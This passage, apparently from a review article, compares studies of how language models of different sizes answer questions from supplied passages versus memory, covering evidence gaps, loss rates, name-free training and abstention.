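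These results are good evidence that a model can answer questions from passages about named people and places without remembering facts about them. Reading may still need other stored knowledge, because the models had learned grammar, word meanings, dates and much common sense. A model with a poor memory can also be poor at reading, as the 135M model could barely answer from passages whether or not its training text included the names.

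It is also unclear whether forgetting caused the improvement. When Cohen and colleagues continued training a standard model on text without names, its average score on tasks with evidence rose from 43.1% to 46.8%, about three-quarters of the gain from training without names from the start. But its closed-book score fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, while the model that had never seen names scored 2.9%. The extra training may have helped by itself, but practice on passages with unfamiliar names may matter more than a lack of memorized facts.

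The codes may also make the task easier, because each code shows whether a name belongs to a person, place or organisation, which narrows the choices for a "who" question. When the models without names were given ordinary text instead of coded text, their score on FEVER, a fact-checking test, fell from 93.8% to 89.6%. Training a standard model to answer from coded passages would show how much the codes help.

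After the "I don't know" training, the paper's text gives average F1 scores of 29.0 and 23.2, but its table gives 34.1 and 28.0. The difference between the two types of model is about six points either way, so the direction of the result is the same. The training runs were very small by current standards, and the effect might be different in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

### How the measures change with size

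In *OKBench*, the evidence gap tends to be widest for mid-sized models. It is 65–72 points for models with a billion parameters or fewer, mostly 76–81 points for those between 1.5 and 12 billion, and 73–77 points for the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Small models gain less from the article because they are worse at reading it. Large models have less to gain because they answer more questions correctly without the article, and their scores with it are already around 90%.

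Gu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more from evidence, but they compare ratios of accuracy with and without it. On Natural Questions, providing the passage multiplied accuracy by an average of 2.4 for the 561M models and 1.9 for the 2.2B models. In percentage points, the larger models gained more, about 25 compared with about one for the smaller models.

The gain rate generally rises with model size and then levels off. Both Pandey's study and *OKBench* found this rise, but the rates themselves differed greatly, and *OKBench* gave its models much better evidence. On its questions, most of the improvement came by about 3 billion parameters. With harder questions or longer documents, the levelling off could come at a larger size.

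The loss rate is the least certain of the three. In Pandey's study, it fell from 57.0% at 1.5B parameters to 41.6% at 7B, and the limits from *OKBench* also fall with size. The loss rate was zero in MexRegQA, where the smallest model had 27B parameters. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) measures the same rate on scientific questions, but with a search system, so its losses include the effects of bad search results.

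A model can also lose a correct answer when the passage is relevant. Park and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked for the original name of Torquay, an Australian resort. It correctly answered "Spring Creek" from memory, but changed its answer to "Puebla" after reading a passage saying that the town was originally Spring Creek and became Puebla in 1882. Question-by-question results with checked passages would show how often small models do this.

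The studies also disagree about whether memory helps reading. Given the original SQuAD passages, nanochat's 1.9B versions scored 73.8% on questions whose answers were in their training data and 68.4% on the others. By exact match, the gap was about 13 points rather than 5. An answer counted as missing from the training data if its exact wording never appeared there, so the missing answers may simply have been longer and harder to match. Results from the models trained without names and from the invented names in *SYNTHWORLDS* point the other way.

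*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 20 open models with search results and found no significant correlation between total size and how often they correctly abstained (−0.24, p = 0.31). With so few models, only a correlation of about 0.45 or stronger would have been significant, so a moderate link remains possible.

Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a very small model can use evidence. Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 71% of the news questions when given the article, while nanochat's 561M versions answered about 6% of the SQuAD questions when given the original passages. The questions differ, but a gap that large probably also reflects how the models were trained. Anyone choosing a model this small should test it on passages known to contain the answers.
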